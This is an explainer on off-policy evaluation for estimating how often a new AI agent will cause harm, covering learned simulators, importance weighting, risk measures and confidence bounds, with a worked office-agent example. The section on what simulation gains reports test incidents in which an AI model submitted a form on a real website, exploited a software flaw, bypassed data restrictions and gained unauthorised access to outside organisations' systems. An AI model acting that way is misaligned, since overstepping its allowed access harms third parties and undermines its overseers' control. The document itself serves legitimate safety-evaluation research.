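# Combining learned simulators with deployment data to estimate the risk of AI agents

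## What is estimated and from what data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision-making system would perform, using records of another system's decisions. It draws on statistics and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. Researchers first applied it to medical treatments, online advertising and robots, and now also apply it to AI agents. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI model that decides which steps to take and which tools to use, instead of following a fixed script.

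A developer who plans to replace one agent with another has a log of what the old agent did and what came of it, and wants to know how often the new agent will cause harm. Releasing the new agent and counting the harms would answer the question, but the harms would then have happened. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that running a new system can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. For language model agents, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, add that a live run can have irreversible side effects.

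The rates being estimated are often tiny. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took conversations that users had held with its predecessor, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as the basis for the forecast. For one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, the worst miss among the 20 kinds they tracked.

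### Policies, trajectories and coverage

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. We write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. A language model is a policy in this sense. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logs, treats the model as a policy that maps prompts and contexts to responses. The *logging policy*, which many papers call the "behaviour policy", is the one that produced the recorded data, and the *target policy* is the new one whose risk the developer wants to estimate.

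A *trajectory* is the complete record of the situations, actions and outcomes in one episode. Liu and colleagues give the example of WebShop, a shopping task for agents. The agent sees a web page and an instruction, responds with text such as a search or a click on "buy now", and receives the next page. This repeats until the episode ends. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in the episode.

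If an episode has $H$ decisions, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of opening situations and $P$ gives the probability of each response the environment can make to an action. Swapping the old agent for the new one changes $\pi$. If the same kinds of users bring the same kinds of tasks, and the surrounding software stays as it was, $\mu$ and $P$ do not change, and that is why the old agent's log holds information about the new agent at all. (In practice an agent often sees only part of the situation, in which case $s_t$ becomes the whole history of what it has seen and done.)

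The *harm rate* is the probability that an episode under the target policy contains a defined harm:

$$h(\pi) = \Pr_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left(\tau \text{ contains a harm}\right).$$

Estimating a harm rate requires a definition of harm. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A developer may well decide to count less serious harms too. The developer also needs a way to apply the definition to thousands of records, and Williams and colleagues used another language model as the grader. The resulting harm rate is the rate at which the grader reports harm, so any harm it misses lowers the rate.

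A *learned simulator*, also called a dynamics model or world model, is fitted to data and predicts what the environment does after each action. It stands in for $P$. A *rollout* is one simulated episode, in which the target policy chooses each action and the simulator predicts the result.

*Coverage* is the condition that the log contains, often enough, the situations and actions that the target policy will produce. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states the minimum version, which is that anything that can happen under the target policy must also have been possible under the logging policy. For actions, this means $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) > 0$. "Often enough" is a stronger requirement, because an action that the old agent took once in a million sessions meets the minimum condition, but the log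 contains very little information about its consequences.

### An agent that can ask or act

A new version of an agent can easily change whether it checks with the user before acting. Anthropic says of its own agents that one that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask will sometimes misread what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in about 500,000 sessions, its programming agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model made these classifications, often without access to the customer's wider system, so the figure is rough.

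A simplified version of this choice shows how the estimates work. In it, an office agent handles one request per session and makes one decision in each, so the horizon is 1. A harm is an irreversible mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

- In 90% of sessions the request is routine, and the chance of harm is 0.1%.
- In the other 10% the request is ambiguous. If the agent asks first, the chance of harm is 0.5%, since it can still misread the answer. If it acts at once, the chance is 4%.

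The old agent asks first in 80% of ambiguous sessions and the new agent in 50%. Their true harm rates are therefore

$$h_{\text{old}} = 0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times (0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 4\%) = 0.21\%,$$

$$h_{\text{new}} = 0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.5\% + 0.5 \times 4\%) = 0.315\%.$$

The same sum in expected counts, per 100,000 sessions:

| Session | Chance of harm | Old agent: sessions | Old agent: harms | New agent: sessions | New agent: harms |
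|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 90,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| Ambiguous, asks first | 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Ambiguous, acts at once | 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 200 |
| All | | 100,000 | 210 | 100,000 | 315 |

The new agent causes 50% more harms than the old one because it acts immediately more often, although it is no more likely to cause harm with any particular action.

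The developer has a log of the old agent's sessions rather than this table. The log records the type of each request, the action taken and whether harm followed. The developer also knows how often each agent asks, because it can give requests to the new agent and record its choices without carrying them out. Where the old agent asked first, nobody knows what would have happened if it had acted at once. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the same gap in medicine, where a record shows how patients fared on the treatment they received but not how they would have fared on the alternatives. This kind of single-decision problem is called a contextual bandit. Coverage holds in the example because the old agent acted at once in about 2,000 of every 100,000 sessions. If it had always asked, the log would contain no evidence on the 4%.

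The developer also has a learned simulator. Its only error is that it puts the harm from acting at once at 2% instead of 4%.

Real logs are rarely complete. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct the logging policy's probabilities by fitting a model to a deployed health coach's past choices. It treats each turn as a single decision about which tool and which style to use, and explicitly makes no claim to unbiased estimates over longer horizons.

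### Three quantities called risk

The harm rate is one of three quantities that people call risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that risk can mean the probability that a system fails in a given time frame, and the time frame matters a good deal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the chance that one query produces a harmful output from the chance that at least one of $n$ queries does, which is $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$ if query $i$ has probability $p_i$. For the office agents, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 sessions is about 88% with the old agent and 96% with the new. Over 10,000 sessions, at least one harm is practically certain with either agent, so this probability is no longer useful for comparing them. It is the right measure when a single harm would be a disaster.

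*Expected cost* also accounts for severity. It is the average cost per episode, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity but doesn't specify how to combine them, and multiplying them is the obvious way. Paté-Cornell calls the result "simple but insufficient" because a cautious decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than an average does. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

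The remaining quantity is the *size of the worst outcomes*. Taking the single worst case is too strict for most purposes, since, as Majumdar and Pavone observe, a car that must never crash could not be driven at all. Two less strict measures come from finance. Value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that an episode exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which value at risk favours the more dangerous of two robot controllers. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. Value at risk at level 0.3 is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so it favours the second, whereas conditional value at risk favours the first.

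The measures give different results for the office agents. Suppose a harm usually costs $1,000 to fix, but one in a hundred of the harms from acting at once costs $1 million.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.21% | 0.315% |
| Expected cost per session | $10.09 | $23.13 |
| Value at risk, level 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of sessions | about $9,000 | about $21,000 |
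| Worst case | $1 million | $1 million |

The new agent is 50% riskier than the old one by harm rate and more than twice as risky by expected cost, but the two are equally risky by value at risk.

All these figures are summaries of one distribution of outcomes. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the term risk functional for any rule that turns such a distribution into a single number. They estimate the distribution from logged trajectories, then compute whichever summaries the user wants. Some summaries need much better data than others. If no cost exceeds $D$, and the estimated cumulative distribution is off by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere, then the expected cost is off by at most $D\epsilon$. For the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$, the earlier paper by Huang and colleagues gives a bound of $D\epsilon/\alpha$, which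 is a thousand times looser for the worst 0.1% of sessions. The harm rate needs the least data, only whether harm occurred in each episode. From here on, "risk" without qualification means the harm rate.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a procedure that turns data into a number, and different data would have given a different number. Its *bias* is the gap between its average result, over all the data sets it might have received, and the truth. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of its results from their own average. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it is the sum of two parts:

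$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat h - h)^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The crudest estimator takes the old agent's rate as the estimate for the new one, and Williams and colleagues used it as a baseline. In the example, its estimates average 0.21%, but the true rate is 0.315%, a bias of −0.105 percentage points. With a log of 10,000 sessions, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.046 points and a root mean squared error of 0.115 points. With a million sessions, the random variation is negligible, but the error is still 0.105 points because more data does not remove the bias.

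The developer could instead run a small live trial, releasing the new agent for 1,000 sessions and counting the harms. This estimator is unbiased, but with only about three harms expected, its standard deviation is 0.177 points. The crude guess has a lower mean squared error. That may not make it the better estimate, because mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, and Jones and colleagues point out that underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

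Measuring any of these errors requires knowing the true value of the quantity being estimated. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, could obtain it by running each target policy 10,000 times, because their environments were games and toy problems. For a deployed agent, the true value becomes known only after release.

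### Three ways to use the data

*Simulated rollouts* run the new agent in the learned simulator many times and count the harms. Fitting the simulator requires records of situations, actions and what followed. The new agent must be able to run inside the simulator, but the old agent's action probabilities are not needed.

*Importance weighting* uses the real outcomes in the log and weights each one by how much more or less likely the new agent was than the old one to take the recorded actions. It also needs both agents' probabilities for those actions. If nobody recorded the old agent's probabilities, the developer has to estimate them.

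*Doubly robust estimation* starts from a model's prediction and adds a weighted correction from the real outcomes. It requires both the outcome model and the action probabilities. Jiang and Li advise fitting the model on one part of the log and computing the correction on another.

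## The case for simulated rollouts

The developer can observe the new agent's choices directly, so it needs the old agent's log only to learn how the environment responds. A simulator that has learned those responses accurately will give the right harm rate for any agent placed in it, no matter how different that agent is from the old one.

### From a log to a harm rate

*Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedure as a short algorithm that adds up rewards. The version below counts harms instead.

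1. Cut the log into single steps, each with a situation, an action, the next situation and the outcome.
2. Fit a model that takes a situation and an action and gives a probability for every possible next situation and outcome. The fitting makes the recorded steps as probable as possible.
3. Draw an opening situation from the log. The new agent chooses an action, the model draws a next situation and outcome, and the two alternate until the episode ends.
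4. Repeat this $n$ times and take the share of episodes that contain a harm.

The estimate is

$$\hat h_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\tau_i \text{ contains a harm}\right],$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is the $i$-th rollout. If the simulator's own harm rate is $\tilde h$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tilde h(1-\tilde h)/n}$. The model has to draw its responses at random in step 3. If it always returned the single most likely response, a harm with a 4% chance would never occur in any rollout.

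### What the developer gains

Tests on live systems can hurt people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Southern's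 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

When an agent submits a form in a learned simulator, the form isn't sent to a real website. The model predicts the page that would have come back. This protects outside systems only if the agent has no other connection to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

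Simulated episodes require only computing time. To estimate a harm rate of 0.2% with a standard deviation one-tenth as large, a developer needs about 50,000 episodes. In live use, those episodes would include about 100 real harms.

A simulator can also evaluate agents whose complete episodes rarely appear in the log. Suppose an episode has 20 decisions with two options each, and the old agent makes the new agent's choice half the time. Only about one logged episode in a million then matches the new agent's choices from start to finish. But as long as different paths keep passing through similar situations, about half the log is informative about any one decision, and the simulator can combine decisions into sequences that the log doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one fitted model can evaluate every policy in the same environment. A developer with 30 candidate versions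 of an agent therefore fits the simulator only once.

Each rollout is a complete trajectory, so a developer can use the same set of rollouts to estimate the harm rate, the expected loss and the average loss in the worst episodes. The worst 0.1% of a log of 10,000 sessions is only ten sessions, but a simulator can generate thousands of episodes in that tail. The developer can also read the simulated episodes that ended in harm to see what led up to it.

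### Predicting one dimension at a time

All of this depends on an accurate simulator, and for a long time simulators of complex environments were not very good. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to an independence assumption. A standard model of a robot took the current state and action and predicted each number in the next state (joint angles, speeds and so on) as if it were independent of the others. Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left with its elbow bent or on the right with its elbow straight. A model that picks the side and the elbow position independently will often send the arm left with a straight elbow, which the real arm never does.

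Their *autoregressive* model predicts the numbers one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = p(r \mid s, a, s')\prod_{i=1}^{d} p(s'_i \mid s, a, s'_1, \dots, s'_{i-1}).$$

Here $s'_i$ is the $i$-th of the $d$ numbers in the next state and $r$ is the reward. Language models generate text the same way, with each word depending on the words before it.

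Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs on nine control tasks in a physics simulator. The tasks ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart, with a state of 5 numbers and 40,000 recorded steps, to making a humanoid run, with a state of 67 numbers and 3 million steps. On the humanoid task, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.35 with the standard model and 0.90 with the autoregressive one. The autoregressive model also had the best median rank correlation and absolute error of all the methods tested. On a task that involved turning an object with a finger, however, its rank correlation was 0.57, while a method that predicts total future reward without simulating the steps reached 0.94. On a task that involved inserting a ball, its ranking of the policies was worse than chance.

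Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to tell good simulators from bad ones before relying on them. They tested *held-out likelihood*, the probability that a fitted model gives to recorded steps left out of the fitting, which anyone with a log can compute. For each of four of the tasks, they fitted 96 models and checked how well each model's estimates correlated with the true returns. Models with high held-out likelihood generally gave accurate evaluations. Among models with low likelihood, it was a much poorer guide to accuracy.

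Two years later, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran groups of ten autoregressive models on a different benchmark and found that the models considerably underestimated the value of most of the best policies. They suspect this happened because the logs came from mediocre policies and rarely reached the states that good policies visit. Their own simulator compresses the state into 16 numbers and predicts from those. It matched or beat the best earlier results in rank correlation on 31 of 32 tasks, but in absolute error on only 15. Ranking policies correctly seems to be quite a bit easier than estimating each one's value accurately, and a developer who needs a harm rate needs an accurate estimate.

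### Joining short segments

A simulator that predicts one step at a time uses each prediction as the input to the next, so its errors can build up over a long episode. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) instead generates several steps at once with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible stretch of states and actions remains. It trains the model on short segments of the log and joins the generated segments end to end, so each starts from the state where the last one stopped. Segments of eight steps worked best, so an episode of 768 steps takes 96 segments.

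In this method the target policy does not take turns with the simulator. The diffusion model generates actions as well as states, and having learned from the log, it generates the kind of actions that the logging policy took. Goli and colleagues therefore steer it. At each stage of noise removal, they nudge the segment $\tau$ in the direction

$$g(\tau) = \alpha\,\nabla_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\nabla_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

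The first term moves the segment toward actions that are likely under the target policy, and the second moves it away from actions that are likely under the logging policy. Without the second term, segments tend to revert to the most common behaviour in the log. Setting $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ would match the exact ratio between the two policies' probabilities, but in practice it can push segments so far from the log that they become infeasible. The best results came with $\lambda$ above zero and below $\alpha$. The trajectories then differ slightly from those the target policy would produce, so the developer accepts some bias to get plausible episodes. This version of simulation also requires the logging policy's probabilities, which ordinary rollouts don't need.

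Goli and colleagues prove an error bound that shows the advantage of short segments. Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action. Their bound grows with $\kappa^w$, where $w$ is the number of steps in a segment, whereas bounds for methods that reweight whole trajectories grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If $\kappa$ is 2, $\kappa^w$ is 256 for 8 steps and has 232 digits for 768 steps. The bound assumes that $\kappa$ is finite, which is the coverage condition again. Goli and colleagues warn that if the target policy often takes actions that the logging policy never took, the generated trajectories may be infeasible and the estimate biased.

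They tested the method on three simulated walking or running robots and two classic control problems, against six other estimators and on three metrics. By their count it was best in 11 of the 15 comparisons:

| Metric | Result for STITCH-OPE on the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | Lowest on four |
| Rank correlation with true performance | Highest on four, near tie on the fifth (0.63 against 0.65) |
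| Regret (how far the policy ranked first falls short of the best one) | Lowest on two |

A diffusion model that generates whole trajectories at once had a clearly smaller error on the running robot HalfCheetah. Goli and colleagues leave open whether the method would help outside robotics.

### Video models of robots

The simulators above predict a list of numbers. A robot that works from camera images needs a simulator that predicts images, so several groups have built video generators. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes the last few frames and the robot's planned movements and generates the frames that follow. The policy uses the last generated frame to plan the robot's next movements, and the cycle repeats.

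The number of episodes a video simulator can supply depends heavily on its speed. In one test, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, an episode has about 250 frames. DriftWorld took 0.0045 seconds per frame on a single processor, and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, took about 2 seconds. At those speeds, 50,000 episodes would take about 16 hours with DriftWorld and more than nine months with Ctrl-World.

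A video model can also learn to ignore the robot's actions and predict very little change, in which case it would give good and bad policies nearly the same score. Lu and colleagues discourage this during training by penalising predictions that stay close to the current frame. For footage of real scenes, they also give more weight to moving parts of the image.

Lu and colleagues tested DriftWorld as an evaluator by running seven policies on the block-pushing task and nine on two object-handling tasks. The correlations between predicted and true performance were 0.976, 0.996 and 0.962. They measured true performance in other simulators, whose physics had been programmed by hand. They used no real robots in these comparisons, although the paper's introduction mentions ranking "real-world policies", and they used footage of real robots only to test image quality. They cite three other learned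 simulators, Veo-Robotics, WorldGym and UniSim, as having ranked real-world policies. Their own results show that a video model can imitate a physics program closely enough to score policies, but imitating a physics program is probably easier than imitating a kitchen or a warehouse.

### The office agents in the simulator

With 2% in place of the true 4% for acting at once, the simulator's harm rate for the new office agent is

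$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.5\% + 0.5 \times 2\%) = 0.215\%,$$

and the true rate is 0.315%. The new agent acts at once on an ambiguous request in 5% of all sessions, so an error of 2 percentage points in those sessions becomes an error of 0.1 points overall. Running more rollouts does nothing about it:

| Rollouts | Standard deviation (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
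|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.100 |

Even this flawed simulator compares well with a small live trial. A thousand rollouts are as accurate as releasing the new agent for 1,000 sessions, and they avoid the three or so harms that the release would cause. Ten thousand rollouts are clearly more accurate than that trial. After a million rollouts, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.206% to 0.224%, and a developer who trusted it would be confident in an estimate that is almost a third too low. The error in expected cost is larger still, because all the million-dollar mistakes come from acting at once. The simulator gives $12.14 per session, while the true figure is $23.13.

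It is better to run both agents in the simulator and compare their simulated harm rates. These are 0.17% for the old agent and 0.215% for the new one, so the new agent looks about 26% more harmful. That is the right direction, but the true increase is 50%. If the developer instead compared the new agent's simulated rate with the old agent's rate of 0.21% in the log, they could easily and wrongly conclude that almost nothing had changed.

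Now consider a whole range of agents that differ only in $p$, the share of ambiguous requests on which they act at once. Their true and simulated harm rates are

$$h(p) = 0.14\% + 0.35\%\,p, \qquad \tilde h(p) = 0.14\% + 0.15\%\,p.$$

Both rise linearly with $p$, so their correlation is exactly 1. This simulator therefore scores perfectly on the measure that Lu and colleagues used, but it underestimates the harm rate of every agent that ever acts immediately.

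Held-out likelihood would barely show the simulator's mistake either, because the old agent acted at once in only 2% of its sessions. On that agent's log, the simulator's average error in predicting harm, measured by log-likelihood, is only about 1% worse than a perfect simulator's. Checking each action separately would reveal the problem. In a log of 100,000 sessions, the simulator predicts about 40 harms in the 2,000 sessions where the old agent acted at once, but the log contains about 80. This check is easy for an agent with two options but much harder for one that writes free text over dozens of steps, because few of its actions occur twice in the same situation.

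## The case for logged data alone

The old office agent's log records about 80 harms in the 2,000 sessions where the agent acted at once, a figure the simulator got wrong. A developer who reweights these outcomes doesn't have to predict the results of acting at once, because they are already in the log.

Supporters of this approach also argue that it makes estimates more credible. Jiang and Li accept strong assumptions in training an agent, but hold that every assumption made in evaluating one makes the estimate less credible. They object particularly to fitted models because it is generally impossible to measure how far the best model of a chosen type lies from the truth, and so to put an error bar on the resulting bias. In economics, Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions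 behind an inference, the less credible it is. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that people can widely agree on weak assumptions but are likely to dispute strong ones. He argues that researchers are still tempted to assume more than they can defend because their colleagues and the public reward definite findings. A company that wants to release its agent is presumably tempted in the same way.

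### How the environment cancels out

Let $Y(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ contains a harm and 0 if not. The new agent's harm rate is the sum of $p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\,Y(\tau)$ over all possible trajectories. Multiplying and dividing by the old agent's probability turns this into an average over the kind of data the developer has:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \sum_\tau p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,Y(\tau), \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}.$$

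Writing out both trajectory probabilities gives

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\mu(s_1)\prod_t \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\mu(s_1)\prod_t \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The opening situations $\mu$ and the environment's responses $P$ appear above and below the line, so they cancel. Only the two agents' action probabilities remain. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged outcomes,

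$$\hat h_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,Y(\tau_i).$$

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) developed several versions for reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. With full coverage, importance sampling is unbiased for a log of any size, however complicated the environment.

Precup and colleagues concede that the logging policy's probabilities may be unknown for a complex agent. A developer who logged the exact prompts and settings of its own language model can recompute them. But if the model always chose its most likely action, the log contains no alternatives and coverage fails. The importance weights are also wrong if the old agent's choices depended on something missing from the log.

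### The office agents, reweighted

On ambiguous requests the new agent acts at once 50% of the time and the old one 20%, so the weight for acting at once is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For asking first it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Routine sessions have a weight of 1. In expected counts for a log of 100,000 sessions:

| Session | Harms in the log | Weight | Reweighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 1 | 90 |
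| Ambiguous, asks first | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Ambiguous, acts at once | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| All | 210 | | 315 |

The result is 0.315%, the new agent's true rate. A real log will differ from these expected counts by chance. One weighted outcome has a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2 Y] - h_{\text{new}}^2 \approx 0.00605,$$

which gives a standard error of about 7.8 percentage points divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The simulator's error stays at 0.1 points.

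| Sessions in the log | Standard error of the reweighted log (points) | Simulator's fixed error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.246 | 0.100 |
| 6,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.100 |

The simulator is more accurate than the log below roughly 6,000 sessions and less accurate above that. This break-even point depends on the simulator's bias. With half the bias, the simulator would remain more accurate up to about 24,000 sessions. The developer can estimate the log's standard error from the log itself, but can't estimate the simulator's bias from the simulator alone.

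Even that standard error can be misleading when the log is small. In about 45% of 1,000-session logs, none of the sessions in which the agent acted at once end in harm. Estimates from these logs average 0.115%, and the standard errors calculated from them are also too small.

Suppose the old agent had always asked first, so the log held no evidence about the 5% of sessions in which the new agent acts at once. Without further assumptions, the new agent's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.115%, if acting at once never causes harm, to 5.115%, if it always does. Manski has long argued for reporting such ranges, and he lists "wishful extrapolation" among the ways researchers arrive at false certainty. Importance sampling would give an estimate of 0.115%, the bottom of the range, because it omits harm from actions that aren't in the log. This omission can be detected from the weights, which should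 average 1 but would average 0.95 because 5% of the new agent's behaviour is missing from the log.

### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

The product of ratios over a whole episode includes decisions that came after the harm and could not have caused it. Precup and colleagues therefore weight each outcome only by the decisions up to that point. If $r_t$ is 1 when the first harm of the episode happens at step $t$, and 0 otherwise, the *per-decision* estimate is

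$$\hat h_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w^{(i)}_{1:t}\,r^{(i)}_t, \qquad w_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Precup and colleagues prove that this version is also unbiased. Its variance is usually lower because it leaves out the later ratios, which average 1 and only add noise.

The *weighted* or *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

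$$\hat h_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,Y(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)}.$$

An unlikely episode with a huge weight now enlarges the denominator as well as the numerator, so it can't push the estimate above 100%. But the estimate is biased, and the bias disappears only as the log grows. With a log of one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's outcome, which on average equals the old agent's harm rate. Jiang and Li describe the version that combines both changes as the most practical of the family.

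Self-normalising lowers the variance of the office developer's estimate by only about 0.3%, because nearly all the outcomes are zero. It would help much more if the developer counted harm-free sessions and subtracted their share from 1. The plain estimate's standard error would then be three times as large, while the self-normalised estimate would not change.

If there are only a few kinds of session, the developer doesn't need weights. They can calculate how often harm followed each action in each situation, then combine these rates using the new agent's probabilities. Li, Munos and Szepesvari (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, found this kind of estimator close to the best possible for many one-decision problems, while two other standard estimators could be arbitrarily worse even with unlimited data. In the office example, it reduces the standard error by only about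 1%. The estimator is also a small simulator with a separate entry for every situation and action, so the two approaches are more alike than their supporters sometimes suggest.

### Upper limits on the harm rate

A developer deciding whether to release an agent may want a limit on its risk more than a best guess. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for calculating a lower bound on a new policy's performance from logged data. The bound exceeds the true performance in at most a chosen share of logs, such as 5%. To get an upper bound on the share of harmful episodes, the developer can score each harm-free episode 1 and each harmful one 0, find a lower bound on the new policy's average score, and subtract it from 1.

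The textbook tool is Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin of error is proportional to the largest value a weighted score could take. Importance weights make that value enormous. In one test, Thomas and colleagues used a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per episode and scores between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 episodes was about 316.

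Their remedy is to cap every weighted score $X_i$ at some value $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With $Z_i = \min(X_i, c)$ and sample variance $\hat V$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{true average} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

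A high cap makes the last term large, and a low one discards real evidence. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. In the car problem the best cap was around 100. The average weighted score was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, no cap | −129,703 |
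| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

They also tested the method on online advertising, with 20 decisions per user and a click on only about 0.4% of the advertisements shown. They ran the test in a simulator fitted to a large company's website data, so they knew that the old policy got 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took data from 2 million users, and the lower bound was still only 0.077. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day would collect that much data in a couple of weeks at most, but few AI agents have as much traffic on a single kind of task.

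For the office agents, counting harm-free sessions in a typical log of 100,000 sessions gives an upper limit of about 0.54% on the new agent's harm rate. Counting harms directly gives a tighter limit of about 0.40%, but it is valid only if coverage is complete. The limit from harm-free sessions is valid even without coverage, because sessions missing from the log count as harmful. If the old agent had always asked first, this limit would be a little above 5.115%, the top of the range the data allow.

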